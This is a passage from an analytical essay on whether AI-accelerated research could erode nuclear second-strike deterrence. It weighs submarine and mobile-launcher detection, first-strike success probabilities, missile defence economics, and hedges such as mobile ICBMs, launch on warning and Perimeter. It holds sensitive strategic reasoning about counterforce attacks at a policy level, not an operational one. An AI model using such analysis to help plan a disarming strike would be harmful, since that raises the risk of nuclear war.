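The 50-year gap implies that the submarine retires in about 2080. Even if research were only five times faster, rather than ten, sensors that would otherwise arrive in about 2080 would arrive at about the time the submarine first went on patrol, so the example doesn't depend much on the exact factor.

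The answer depends heavily on what a century of extra research would achieve. Navies have already spent more than a century trying to find submarines, and the best ones are still very hard to find, partly because builders made them quieter while the hunters improved their sensors. If AI sped up both kinds of research equally, the balance might change little in theory. In practice, the hunters could have an advantage, because a navy can install new software in months but needs many years to build a quieter submarine.

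Pruet and colleagues present the example as a supposition, and say that there are very few measurements of AI's effect on science and "no sound ability to project into the future." They also quote people who disagree widely. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan warned that AI could slow science down if it helps wrong theories survive by making good predictions from them. Microsoft's chief executive said the company wanted to compress 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25. That is also a factor of ten, but it is a company's goal, not a measured result. OpenAI has a commercial interest in AI seeming powerful, so its staff's admission that they can't predict the effect deserves more weight than the example.

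The paper gives some reasons to take the example seriously. Researchers have long tried to use AI to pick out the slight magnetic disturbance that a steel hull makes. Superconductors, which conduct electricity without resistance, make very sensitive magnetic sensors, but they need extreme cold. AI is starting to show promise in the search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, although nobody has confirmed a breakthrough. Even after a breakthrough, engineers would have to make the material, build it into a sensor that worked on a moving drone, and put many of those drones in the sea.

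Faster research can weaken force diversity as a hedge by making unrelated breakthroughs more likely to arrive close together. Suppose that at the normal pace of research, a breakthrough against each of three legs would occur on average once every 200 years, independently of the others. The chance of all three occurring in a given decade is about 1 in 8,600. If research is ten times faster, the chance is about 1 in 16. These numbers are illustrative, and they assume that a breakthrough is possible against every leg. Faster research will not produce a way to find submarines in deep water if physics allows no practical one.

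How evenly AI improves across fields also matters. Pruet and colleagues observe that large AI models have tended to improve at mathematics, coding, writing and other tasks together. If this continues, the first group to pass one important threshold will probably be the first to pass many. But they also describe "spiky" AI, which is extraordinary in a few areas, such as cyber security, and ordinary in others. A spiky AI might threaten command networks years before it could help much with oceanography.

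### Which discoveries would an attacker need?

In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale writes that AI-assisted research might provide more precise missiles, ways to locate submarines and mobile launchers, and defences against a retaliatory strike. Such defences would matter most for force diversity, because a good enough defence could stop missiles from silos, trucks and submarines alike, as Russian leaders have long feared.

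AI would help with part of that problem. Winter-Levy said it could predict a missile's path more quickly and better distinguish real warheads from decoys. But he expected an opponent to hide its decoys during tests, or to alter the tests to mislead any software that learned from them. A defence would also take years to build, and opponents would be able to see it being built.

Some proposed ways of finding hidden forces are weaker than they sound. The Modern War Institute suggests that a very advanced AI might detect tiny changes in sea temperature, the faint wakes of submarines, or subatomic particles called neutrinos from missile exhausts. The idea about missile exhausts is probably a mistake, since burning rocket fuel is a chemical reaction and doesn't produce neutrinos. A submarine's reactor does produce them, but they pass through matter so easily that even a huge detector catches very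 few, and a better computer can't analyse the ones it misses.

History gives a more convincing reason to worry about how quickly new weapons could arrive. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, imagines that the United States had acquired a finished ICBM force in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines. In reality, new weapons arrived slowly enough for each side to adapt. The essay predicts that a state with automated military research could gain a lead of several years or even decades over its rivals. But finding and destroying an opponent's weapons probably would not be enough on its own to overcome nuclear deterrence.

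The size of the lead therefore matters a great deal. *Against racing to AGI* argues that there may be no level of AI that gives its owner dominance over a rival one step behind. A state might need to be far ahead, and rivals could narrow the gap by stealing the leading AI models or training their own on the models' answers. A rival only slightly behind might find the weakness in its own submarines soon after the leader did. But AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that countries with much weaker AI would struggle to develop countermeasures in time. These could include nuclear states that have several legs but little advanced AI, since that variety doesn't help them find weaknesses in their forces.

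### What has AI discovered so far?

By late 2026 AI systems had made discoveries in more than one field, so a single system that finds weaknesses in several nuclear forces is less hypothetical than when analysts first wrote about it. On 6 October, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results ranging from number theory to algebraic geometry. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and OpenAI warned that the unchecked ones might contain errors.

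AI systems have also found weaknesses in many kinds of software. In September, OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the highest level for cyber capability in its safety framework.

This is good evidence that one system can find unrelated things in the same year. It is weaker evidence that a system could find submarines, because mathematics and software are unusual in that most answers are easy to check. In these fields, an AI can try thousands of ideas, discard the failures and learn from the successes. Pruet and colleagues similarly write that progress so far has favoured problems with a clear right and wrong answer.

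The next table compares how someone might check an answer to different problems.

| Problem | How to check an answer | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | A computer goes through each step | Very little, if the statement is the intended one |
| Finding a flaw in ordinary software | Test it on a copy | Differences between the copy and the real system |
| Finding a flaw in a nuclear command network | Test it on a model | Anything secret that the model leaves out |
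| Finding mobile launchers | Compare with other images and reports | Launchers that no sensor saw |
| Finding submarines on patrol | Trials at sea | Other submarines, depths and weather |

The evidence from software applies less well to nuclear command networks, because an attacker usually can't get a copy of one. Mobile launchers fall somewhere between software and command networks. An intelligence agency can often confirm that it has found a real launcher, but it can't easily count the ones it has missed, and a successful first strike might depend on that number.

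Submarine detection may be easier to test than the table implies. A navy knows where its own submarines were on any past date, so it can search old recordings for them to see whether a new method works. An AI could run this test millions of times without new trials at sea. But a method that works on that navy's submarines might fail on an opponent's, which have different machinery and hulls and patrol in different waters. Old recordings are also useless if the instruments never measured the signal the method depends on.

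### How fast can sensors reach the sea?

Recent British projects give some idea of how fast the physical work moves. Australia, Britain and the United States announced a joint project on underwater drones in May 2026 and finished a week of trials off San Diego that October. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *UK sets pace on new undersea sensors to detect threats*, the drones will carry new equipment from 2027, including a detailed imaging sonar and a sensor for detecting submarines.

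In November Britain announced Atlantic Net, a network of drones and sensors to search for Russian submarines in the North Atlantic and protect undersea cables. The Ministry of Defence's *£90 million investment for new drones and sensors to protect undersea cables* says the network will also help protect the British nuclear deterrent. According to SlashGear's *$120M 'Atlantic Net' Will Hunt Russian Submarines That Could Attack Underwater Cables* (2026), AI software will sort the sounds, naval staff will analyse the results, and the service should begin in 2027.

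These projects suggest that new sensors take a year or two to reach the sea, even when AI can analyse the data at once. That is slow compared with mathematics, but very fast compared with building a submarine. The whole investment in Atlantic Net is also only about 1 per cent of the estimated cost of one new American attack submarine, which Shephard Media's *US Navy opens SSN(X) design competition as estimated costs top $10 billion* puts at more than $10 billion.

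Neither project shows that the oceans are becoming transparent. Atlantic Net covers part of one ocean and mainly targets submarines that approach cables, not missile submarines that stay far away from everyone. According to SlashGear, American seabed microphones also became less effective during the Cold War as Soviet submarines grew quieter. Winter-Levy cited the analyst Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for retaliation for at least another 20 years. Like the GAO's forecast in the 1990s, that judgement is more convincing for known detection methods than for those a superintelligence might invent.

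### Do physical differences still keep discoveries separate?

Because the legs differ physically, an attacker still has to make separate discoveries. A method for recognising trucks in satellite images is almost no use for interpreting sounds in deep water, and neither ability helps a missile penetrate a silo. Each method needs its own measurements and trials.

If an opponent has a superintelligence, keeping several kinds of nuclear force no longer guarantees that their weaknesses will be discovered many years apart. The Scowcroft Commission's argument that a triad divides an opponent's research rested on the assumption that good scientists were scarce. A state with a superintelligence could run thousands of copies of it and work on every leg at once. The state would still have a limited number of ships, satellites and test ranges, and their crews and engineers would have to divide their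 time. A triad would therefore still slow an attacker down, but mostly in testing and building, and much less in coming up with ideas.

For now, three separate breakthroughs in the same few years seem unlikely, mainly because submarines on patrol are so hard to find. Two are easier to imagine, since a state could get much better at tracking mobile launchers and find a serious flaw in a command network without learning to find submarines. Russia and China would have the most to fear from that combination because both use mobile ICBMs. The United States would be more exposed to a flaw in command and warning, which could weaken its submarines, silos and bombers together even though each survives in a different way.

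## Would finding the weaknesses be enough to prevent retaliation?

An attacker that had learned to find an opponent's submarines and mobile launchers would still have to destroy nearly all of them before they could fire. Strategists call a completely successful attack a "splendid first strike". In an 80,000 Hours interview published in March 2026, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani described three ways to escape retaliation: destroying the opponent's weapons, stopping the order to use them from getting through, or shooting down the missiles after launch. They think nuclear deterrence will probably survive AI, but Govind Pimpale argued in AI Frontiers three months later that a large enough lead in AI could endanger it.

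### What comes after a discovery

Finding a submarine once is much easier than knowing where every submarine is at a chosen hour. An attacker needs enough sensors to watch huge areas continuously. Winter-Levy said that covering the oceans might take millions of sensors, some in waters where the opponent could sabotage them. The attacker also needs weapons that can reach each target before it moves, with spares in case the first ones miss. It has to strike every leg within a short time, because an attack on one leg would alert the forces in the others.

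Cutting the opponent's leaders off from their forces may not be enough either. Some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may order retaliation. The commander opens it after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to ensure retaliation if its leaders died.

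The attacker would also need great confidence in a plan that nobody could rehearse, because a navy can practise following one submarine but not destroying a whole nuclear force. Winter-Levy expected testing, changes in doctrine and political approval to take much longer than the technical breakthrough. Lalwani asked listeners to imagine telling the president that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to decide whether to believe it, and then whether to risk the country's survival on it.

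### Ten submarines at sea

Suppose an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of finding and destroying each of ten submarines at sea, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all ten is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 per cent. Even this attacker would have about a 40 per cent chance of leaving at least one.

| Chance of destroying each submarine | All destroyed if one is at sea | All destroyed if four are at sea | All destroyed if ten are at sea |
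|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 66% | 35% |
| 95% | 95% | 81% | 60% |
| 99% | 99% | 96% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99% |

One surviving submarine could do enormous damage, since an operational American boat carries roughly 80 warheads on average.

However, the attacker's mistakes may be linked. The attacker might track all ten submarines with the same software and the same assumptions about how they sound, so one error could make it miss them all. Suppose there is a 4 per cent chance that the method finds nothing, and that otherwise the attacker destroys each submarine with 99 per cent probability. Each submarine still has about a 95 per cent chance of being destroyed, but the outcomes change a great deal.

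| Outcome | Separate errors | Possible shared error |
|---|---|---|
| All ten destroyed | 60% | 87% |
| Between one and nine survive | 40% | 9% |
| All ten survive | Almost never | 4% |

The shared error makes the attacker more likely to succeed completely, but it also creates a 4 per cent chance that the attacker will face about 800 warheads. The attacker may have no way to discover the error beforehand. A defender that deliberately deceived the tracking system would try to create this kind of error.

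A country with one submarine on patrol, as Britain usually has, gets no protection from numbers. An attacker can also wait until it knows where the submarine is. If it knows any given submarine's position half the time, it can attack a lone submarine about every second day. It would know the positions of ten submarines at once on only about one day in 1,000, if its chances of tracking each were independent.

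Large numbers also protect missiles in silos, even though the silos' positions are known. If an attack had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 400 missiles, four would survive on average, and the chance of destroying all 400 would be less than 2 per cent.

### An American attack on Russia

In a well-known calculation, Lieber and Press (2006, *The End of MAD?*) modelled an American first strike on Russia's long-range nuclear forces and found that it could succeed. They concluded that the United States was on the verge of "nuclear primacy", the ability to disarm Russia or China by striking first.

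Their main scenario was a surprise attack in peacetime, with Russian forces on low alert and a warning system too poor to give leaders time to launch. They used standard estimates of how accurate and reliable American weapons were. In a shorter version for *Foreign Affairs*, they reported that the attack would still destroy the whole Russian force if American weapons were 20 per cent less accurate than they had assumed, if those weapons were only 70 per cent reliable, or if Russian silos were 50 per cent harder. They added that a real attack would involve many uncertainties.

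In *Open to question*, Podvig (2006) argued that the model was wrong about how Russia operated its forces. Lieber and Press had written that Russia's mobile missiles "rarely patrol". Podvig replied that outsiders knew very little about the patrols, and that the rate might well be low but it was a stretch to assume it was zero. He also thought the Russian warning system had lost surprisingly little of its effectiveness, and he called it "simply impossible" that Russian leaders would learn of the attack only when the warheads exploded.

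Having even a few launchers on patrol matters a lot. If only 5 per cent of Russia's present mobile ICBMs were on patrol and escaped, about ten launchers would survive with 28 warheads. Pimpale thinks AI could make a disarming attack feasible, but also writes that the 2006 model makes several optimistic assumptions.

Russia had a full triad in 2006, but in the model a single attack could still destroy it. Missile trucks and submarines can't hide while they sit at their bases, so low alert made both vulnerable at the same time.

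Lieber and Press argued in their 2017 work on counterforce that faster technological change calls for more diverse forces. That fits the case for hedging, but their earlier model suggests that a state must also keep enough of each force ready, or a single surprise attack could catch them all.

### China's uncertain retaliation

Wu (2020), in *Living with Uncertainty*, modelled attacks on China by the Soviet Union in 1984 and by the United States in 2000 and 2010. Wu used a simplified nuclear exchange model, as Lieber and Press did, but asked how much China needed in order to deter an attack. He found that China's ability to retaliate had been, and remained, "far from assured", and concluded that China set a very low standard for effective deterrence.

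An attacker needs more than a good chance of success. In an earlier article, *Certainty of Uncertainty*, Wu described China as relying on "first strike uncertainty", which means preventing an opponent from being confident that it could destroy every weapon. This strategy works only if the uncertainty is large enough to deter an attack.

The same force can look weak to its owner and dangerous to an attacker. Suppose a country has 20 missiles, and each has a 10 per cent chance of surviving an attack, independently of the others. On average, only two would survive, far fewer than American planners have usually wanted for their own country. But the chance that at least one survives is 88 per cent, so an attacker unwilling to lose even one city would probably not strike.

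China accepted this risk partly because it put political control of its weapons ahead of their survival, according to a Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory summary of a talk by Wu (2019). The summary also called it highly unlikely that the United States could push China's deterrent below its 2010 level, given China's economic and technical capacity. China has since built hundreds of silos, which supports that forecast but is less reassuring about a secret breakthrough.

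Neither model tested the effects of advanced AI. Pimpale's longer essay discusses those effects in detail but only qualitatively, because much of the information needed for a full calculation is classified.

### Could AI make the attack affordable?

Pimpale lists six things an attacker must do: prevent launch on warning, destroy the submarines, destroy the mobile launchers, destroy the silos, stop any missiles that survive, and overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons. He argues that none of these is physically impossible, and that the cost of doing them all at the necessary scale has protected deterrence. He expects that by the mid-2030s, AI will be able to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten.

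This would not require a superintelligence. Pimpale imagines AI systems that do most engineering, programming and project management around the clock, which would let a country build surveillance satellites, interceptors and more accurate missiles at the same time. He thinks only the United States and China could attempt this, and that it would take two to five years once one of them had a large enough lead.

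His evidence on costs comes partly from the accounts of two space launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration and sales another 21 to 22 per cent. Most of the spending in these categories is for intellectual work that AI might take over. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent goes to making and delivering the product.

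These figures support a large saving but not a tenfold one. If AI made all the research and administration free and changed nothing else, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold saving, production costs would also have to fall by between two thirds and four fifths. Pimpale gives reasons why they might. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand, because the maker has to recover the cost of design and testing from a small number of sales. But such savings would have to spread through the whole supply chain, including firms that still need to run physical tests.

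Pimpale also accepts that AI will stop speeding up development once experiments can't keep up with it. This probably limits submarine detection more than most projects, because it involves trials at sea.

### Countermeasures

Winter-Levy and Lalwani's strongest reason for optimism is that the defender can counter better detection, often cheaply. A country can cover roads with netting, build vehicles that look like missile launchers, or play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. None of this requires AI as good as the attacker's. The attacker has to see through every trick, because the defender can retaliate with only a few surviving weapons.

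Pimpale agrees that building more weapons would work in the short term, but argues that the attacker could adapt faster and spend less on each new step. If the missiles and interceptors needed to defeat a new silo cost less than the silo, the defender will eventually run out of money.

Which of them is right depends on the countermeasure. Pimpale's argument applies well to an arms race in submarines, but less well to netting. Even if satellites cost a tenth of what they do today, an attacker might still spend far more on looking under the net than the defender spent on putting it up. Decoys can also be cheap, but like the MX simulators, they might all share one flaw.

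AI could also improve military deception. The analyst Edward Geist argues that it may act as a "fog of war machine," according to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*. Lalwani also cited Geist's work, because a state can be certain it has found every weapon only if it is certain it has seen through every deception.

Countermeasures take time, though, and the defender has to know it needs them. Winter-Levy said the outcome depends on whether AI progress produces a military advantage faster than other states can adapt. If it does, there could be dangerous periods before they adapt. The United States had a milder advantage of this kind when it could follow many Soviet submarines during the Cold War. Lalwani said a very fast takeoff, in which AI went from below human ability to far above it within weeks or months, "could really change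 the calculus".

Pimpale's large projects would be visible. An attacker might disguise the purpose of its satellites, but he admits that spies could expose the scheme.

### Missile defence

Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that missile defence could protect a country from a large attack. They cite an estimate of about $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might stop North Korea's ICBMs but certainly couldn't stop Russia's. That is about $175 billion a year, almost twice the projected annual cost of all American nuclear forces. Attackers can also add decoys, which usually cost much less than interceptors, or use weapons that don't fly through space.

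Pimpale calls missile defence the part that "makes the whole scheme viable". Its job would be easier because it would have to stop only the missiles that survived the first strike. He gives each current American interceptor a 55 per cent chance of success and acknowledges that there are far too few of them. He suggests that AI could make thousands of cheap ground-based interceptors and about 100,000 in space affordable.

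Even the easier job would take many interceptors. Suppose one submarine with 80 warheads survived and fired them all. If his 55 per cent figure is right and each shot is independent, the attacker would need nine interceptors per warhead, or 720 in total, for about a 94 per cent chance of stopping them all. If each warhead came with five convincing decoys, the attacker would need 4,320 for the same chance. A space-based system would need many more, because most of its interceptors would be over other parts of the world when the submarine fired.

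Pimpale illustrates the economics with a missile that costs $1 million and an interceptor whose price falls a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000. The tenfold fall he predicts in AI Frontiers would only bring the interceptor down to the price of the missile, and the attacker would still need several interceptors for each warhead. Missile defence would therefore have to become much cheaper or more reliable before it could make up for missing a submarine, though it could make up for missing a few single-warhead missiles much sooner.

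### How much retaliation would an attacker accept?

An attacker that could tolerate some retaliation would not need a perfect first strike. Winter-Levy described two schools of thought. Most academic experts hold that improving a state's ability to strike first hardly matters unless it can destroy nearly all of an opponent's arsenal, because even 10 per cent of a large arsenal would devastate the attacker. Ten per cent of Russia's deployed long-range warheads would be about 180. The other school, which has long guided American policy, favours "damage limitation". Its supporters think losing two cities is very different from losing 20, so a state should try to destroy as much of an opponent's force as it can.

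Glaser and Fetter's *Should the United States Reject MAD?* (2016) examined damage limitation against China and concluded that the United States should not pursue it. Winter-Levy treated the question as political, because no technical calculation can show how much damage a country's leaders would accept.

Pimpale writes that an attacker's willingness to lose "a city or two" would matter a lot, and that authoritarian governments or countries already at war might accept greater losses. He argues that very accurate missiles with small warheads could reduce deaths in the target country from millions to tens of thousands, which might weaken moral objections to attacking.

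But in the submarine example, one surviving submarine means about 80 warheads, enough to destroy far more than a city or two. A leader with Pimpale's level of tolerance would still need a nearly perfect attack or a very good missile defence.

Leaders have also held back when they had a large advantage. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union. Winter-Levy attributed this partly to moral concerns and to doubts that the American public would accept such an attack. Pimpale replied that a state with nuclear primacy might not have to attack, because an opponent that knew it couldn't retaliate might give in. Winter-Levy doubted that such power would bring complete political control, and pointed out that the United States did not win in Vietnam or Afghanistan despite overwhelming technical superiority.

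Such a threat would also alert the opponent to the weakness it relied on. If the attacker kept the weakness secret, it would have to rely on a plan it had never tested, and the opponent might still have one submarine that the attacker had missed.

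## What could a state add if diversity alone no longer protected it?

A state that expected several of its forces to become vulnerable in the same few years could build a force that survives in another way, prepare to retaliate faster, look for its own weaknesses before an opponent does, or agree on limits with its rivals. The quickest of these options are mostly the most dangerous. The options also differ in cost and in whether they still help when several forces weaken together.

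### Putting American ICBMs on trucks

The United States is replacing Minuteman with a new ICBM called Sentinel. Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation proposed buying 50 extra Sentinels and mounting them on trucks, in case an opponent learns to find American submarines. The new Columbia-class boats should serve until the early 2080s, and Peters doubted that anyone could be sure a design from the 2020s would stay hidden that long. The trucks would stay in garrisons on existing missile bases but leave during exercises and crises, driving a few hundred miles a day. With three warheads per missile, they would carry 150 warheads in total. Peters estimated the extra cost at about $20 billion over 50 years.

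Trucks already on the road would be a useful hedge against a detection breakthrough at sea, but Peters's trucks would spend most of peacetime at known bases, where a surprise attack could catch them along with the parked bombers. The President's Commission on Strategic Forces warned in 1983 that a fairly small attack could threaten mobile missiles unless the launchers were hardened or spread widely across the country in peacetime. The commission was especially interested in hardened launchers, which could stay on military land, and wanted a missile of about 15 tons, compared with nearly 100 for the MX.

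Putting missiles on trucks would also give little protection against an AI that was good at analysing satellite images. Gottemoeller (2021) noted in *The Standstill Conundrum* that commercial satellites can observe the same place several times a day, even through darkness and cloud. She thought they were already starting to make Russian and Chinese mobile missiles harder to hide. An opponent with a superintelligence that could find submarines in deep water could probably find trucks too.

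Heritage Foundation's *Forge Ahead With the Sentinel ICBM, but Consider Making It Mobile* argues that trucks would be quicker and cheaper than new silos, which Sentinel needs because the Air Force has decided that the old ones cannot last into the late 2070s. That may be true of the launchers, but the trucks would also need the Sentinel missile. The GAO dates the start of the programme to 2016 and gives March 2028 as the rescheduled first flight, though the Air Force now expects to fly the missile in 2027 and field the first ones in the early 2030s, according to Military Times' *Sentinel ICBM achieves vertical stacking ahead of 2027 initial flight testing* (2026). General Dale White, who directs the Pentagon's most critical weapons programmes, said of the cost, "I don't think we're anywhere near a number right now." The cost estimate for a mobile version is therefore uncertain too.

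The supply of warheads could also limit the size of a mobile force. The first Sentinels will carry W87-0 warheads taken from Minuteman missiles, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that the first new W87-1 is due in fiscal year 2033.

### Smaller submarines

The President's Commission on Strategic Forces wanted research on smaller missile submarines to begin in 1983, so that the Navy could build them quickly if Soviet anti-submarine warfare improved. It hoped that the new boats and their missiles would also present an attacker with "radically different problems" from those Trident posed.

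Suppose a navy has 800 warheads at sea, and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each submarine, independently of the others. On average 40 warheads survive, whether the navy spreads the 800 over ten submarines or 40. But the chance that at least one submarine survives rises from 40 per cent with ten submarines to 87 per cent with 40. This increase would matter a great deal to an attacker unwilling to accept any retaliation.

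If the attacker could destroy each boat with 99.9 per cent probability, however, even 40 boats would leave only a 4 per cent chance that at least one survived. Smaller submarines would therefore help against a fairly good detection method, but would help little against a nearly perfect one. They would also need more crews and reactors for the same number of warheads. The Navy instead chose another large design, the Columbia class.

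### A nuclear cruise missile on attack submarines

The Navy is developing a nuclear-armed cruise missile, SLCM-N, for its attack submarines, which mainly hunt ships and other submarines. The Biden administration cancelled the missile in 2022, but Congress revived it the next year and set a goal of having it in service by 2034. In 2025 Congress provided $2 billion for the missile and $400 million for its warhead.

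The missile's main purpose is to give the president a limited response if Russia or China uses a small nuclear weapon in a regional war. It could also serve as a hedge, because an attacker would have more nuclear-armed submarines to find. It flies low, so like Russia's Burevestnik, it would avoid defences designed to stop warheads in space. But its range is only regional, and the submarine carrying it still has to stay hidden.

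Nelson and Kvaratskhelia (2026), in *Future-Proofing U.S. Nuclear Policy*, studied how useful the missile would be in different futures. They interviewed 18 nuclear experts, using about 50 questions, and then ran a planning exercise set in the mid-2030s. Its four futures differed in how fast technology was changing and whether other countries saw American nuclear forces as defensive or offensive.

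| Future | Technological change | How others see US forces | Effect of the missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed Deterrence | Steady | Defensive | Small |
| Assertive Stability | Steady | Offensive | Helps before a war, adds danger during one |
| Adaptive Deterrence | Disruptive | Defensive | Useful in narrow conditions |
| Technological Coercion | Disruptive | Offensive | Mostly adds danger |

Experts also estimated the chances of various events by 2035. Their answers best fitted the Adaptive Deterrence future, partly because they thought submarines might well become easier to find. The group assigned to that future quickly agreed that the missile would be stabilising and, even if the oceans became transparent, no more vulnerable than other nuclear forces. Nelson and Kvaratskhelia observed that the group did not closely examine assumptions that might have changed its answer.

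The group's argument is also a weak case for a hedge, because the United States could lose its attack submarines and missile submarines at once if an opponent can find both with equal ease. Nelson and Kvaratskhelia called the missile "a hedge, not a fix" and recommended investments that reduce reliance on any single way of surviving. Another weapon on submarines is a poor choice by that standard.

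In December 2025 Donald Trump said that a planned class of battleships would also carry the missile. Some of the experts thought visible ships might reassure allies, but the ships would be easier to find and could tempt an opponent to strike first. On a submarine, each nuclear missile takes the place of a conventional one, and the crew cannot reload at sea. In a war, an opponent might also mistake a conventional cruise missile for a nuclear one.

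### Launching before the warheads land

Launch on warning can protect retaliation even if an opponent knows where every weapon is, because the missiles leave before the attack arrives. The United States could do this today because it has kept ICBMs on alert since 1959, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). China appears to be moving toward launch on warning too. US General Gebara (2026) told the House of Representatives in April that this shift, together with China's new weapons, would give its leaders new options for nuclear coercion.

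Launching on warning is dangerous because leaders may have only minutes to decide, and they can't recall or destroy an ICBM after launching it. Warning systems have produced serious false alarms. In November 1979 a training program made American computers show a large Soviet attack. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system showed five American missiles that did not exist. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as false, partly because he expected a real attack to be much larger.

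Leaders who trust their submarines to survive can wait for more evidence of an attack before launching. Gottemoeller argued that if concealment disappears, leaders will face the same "use-or-lose" pressure with submarines and mobile missiles as with missiles in silos. They would then have a stronger reason to launch on warning, even though a false alarm would be more likely to start a war.

Suppose a force that relies on launch on warning has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of firing by mistake, or about 3 per cent over 30 years. Suppose also that an opponent that had found all the hidden forces would attack in one case out of ten, unless launch on warning deterred it. If the opponent has a 10 per cent chance of finding them during those 30 years, the policy has a 1 per cent chance of preventing an attack and a 3 per cent chance of causing a war. If the chance of discovery rises to 50 per cent,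 the chance of preventing an attack rises to 5 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why a government might reasonably reject launch on warning today and adopt it after learning of a breakthrough.

A launch-on-warning policy would fail against an opponent that could blind the warning sensors, and false data from an opponent or a third party might cause a mistaken launch. A country without warning satellites would need years to build them.

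### Delegated authority and Perimeter

If an opponent can cut leaders off from their forces, faster warning may not help. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggests that an attack on the command system probably couldn't stop retaliation for good but might delay the order by minutes or hours. The attacker could use that time to hunt for surviving weapons, so it wouldn't have to destroy them all at once.

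Leaders can remove much of this advantage by authorizing commanders in advance to retaliate if they lose contact with the government. Dwight Eisenhower gave some senior American commanders such authority in the late 1950s. Arranging this takes little time or money, although a government may also have to change the locks and codes on its weapons. Advance authority works against many kinds of attack on communications, including ones nobody has thought of, but it does not protect the weapons themselves.

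Delegating launch authority would allow more people to start a nuclear war. A commander might also mistake a technical failure for the destruction of the government. That risk would grow if an AI could cut communications, imitate a leader's voice or create convincing evidence of an attack. Sagan's warning about redundancy applies here, because each additional person with launch authority protects against a missing order but adds another possible source of error.

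The Soviet Union tried to reduce these risks in its Perimeter system by setting conditions for a launch. According to former Soviet officers, leaders would switch the system on in a crisis. It would then check for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and for loss of contact with the high command. If it found both, a small team in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would fly across the country and transmit firing orders to the remaining missiles. Russia has said it still has the system.

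Perimeter could make a mistaken war less likely, because a leader who knows that retaliation will follow even if everyone in the capital dies has less reason to fire on an uncertain warning. Because it requires actual explosions, it is also safer than a system that relies only on radar and satellites. But the sensors could be wrong, a limited attack or an accident could look like the start of a full-scale attack, and the team in the bunker would have very little information.

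Perimeter also needs missiles that have survived. It would help Russia if an opponent had found a flaw in Russian communications, but it would help little if the opponent had also destroyed the launchers. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret for years, during which the system could not deter American leaders who did not know about it.

States could face more pressure to automate retaliation. In Nelson and Kvaratskhelia's most dangerous scenario, Chinese planners consider automating more of their nuclear decisions, and fear of American weapons strengthens the case for launch on warning. The scenario is not evidence that China plans to do this. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggests that a desperate state might threaten to use weapons whose effects nobody could contain. The state would not need to get through its opponent's defences to carry out the threat, but an accident could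 kill people everywhere, including in the state that made the threat.

### Looking for weaknesses before an opponent does

The US Navy runs a submarine security programme to learn how an opponent might detect its missile submarines. In 1983 the President's Commission on Strategic Forces described a "longstanding program to avoid technological surprise" in this field and called it vital. The Navy has published little about the work. In principle, its researchers can calculate how strong a signal any proposed detection method should find, then test the method on American submarines at sea. If it works, the Navy can change its equipment or patrols without the opponent learning why.

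AI could widen this search by using data that an attacker lacks, such as the exact positions of submarines and their maintenance records. A single system with access to all three legs might also find a common cause that separate programmes would miss. However, it would put many secrets in one place, and a spy who stole the results would have a list of the country's weaknesses.

The search would cost much less than a new leg and could begin almost at once, but the repair may be much harder. *Transparent Oceans?*, an Australian study, predicts that by the 2050s better ways of hiding submarines will reduce the chance of detecting them only from "very likely" to "likely". Sanchez, in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, is much less worried. He examined quantum sensors, AI, satellites and advanced acoustics, and found that only AI analysis of sonar recordings offers a real improvement in detection,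 which would be gradual. His conclusion is about the near term, so both studies could be right.

Even a modest reduction in the chance of detecting each submarine could help. Suppose that chance falls from 90 per cent ("very likely") to 70 per cent ("likely"). With ten submarines at sea and independent chances, the probability of finding all ten falls from 35 per cent to about 3 per cent. The benefit would be smaller if the attacker could keep searching until it had found every boat.

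### Could a state with weaker AI do the same?

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* claims that Russia has almost no ability to compete in AI and that the smaller nuclear states are even more exposed. Such a state could try to borrow AI from an ally, as Russia might from China or Britain from the United States. But the borrower would have to trust the supplier with its most sensitive data or run the model on its own computers, and the supplier might keep its best model for itself.

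A weaker system would still have better information about the state's own forces. Having several legs also helps, because the state needs to fix only one. Suppose an opponent has found a weakness in each of three legs, and the state has a 20 per cent chance of finding and fixing each weakness in time. If those chances are independent, the state has a 49 per cent chance of saving at least one leg. If the chance of fixing each weakness is 50 per cent, the chance of saving at least one leg rises to 88 per cent.

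The real chances would probably be lower, since a weak AI is likely to find the easy problems and miss the hard ones in every leg. Fixing a weakness in time would also be difficult if it required a new submarine. Still, these figures suggest that force diversity and the search for weaknesses work better together than either does alone.

### Restraint by agreement

Gottemoeller, the New START negotiator, called a future in which no nuclear state can be sure of retaliating after a first strike the "standstill conundrum". In 2021 she expected it in 20 or 25 years. Better satellites would expose mobile missiles, and quantum sensors might expose submarines, although she had long been sceptical that they could.

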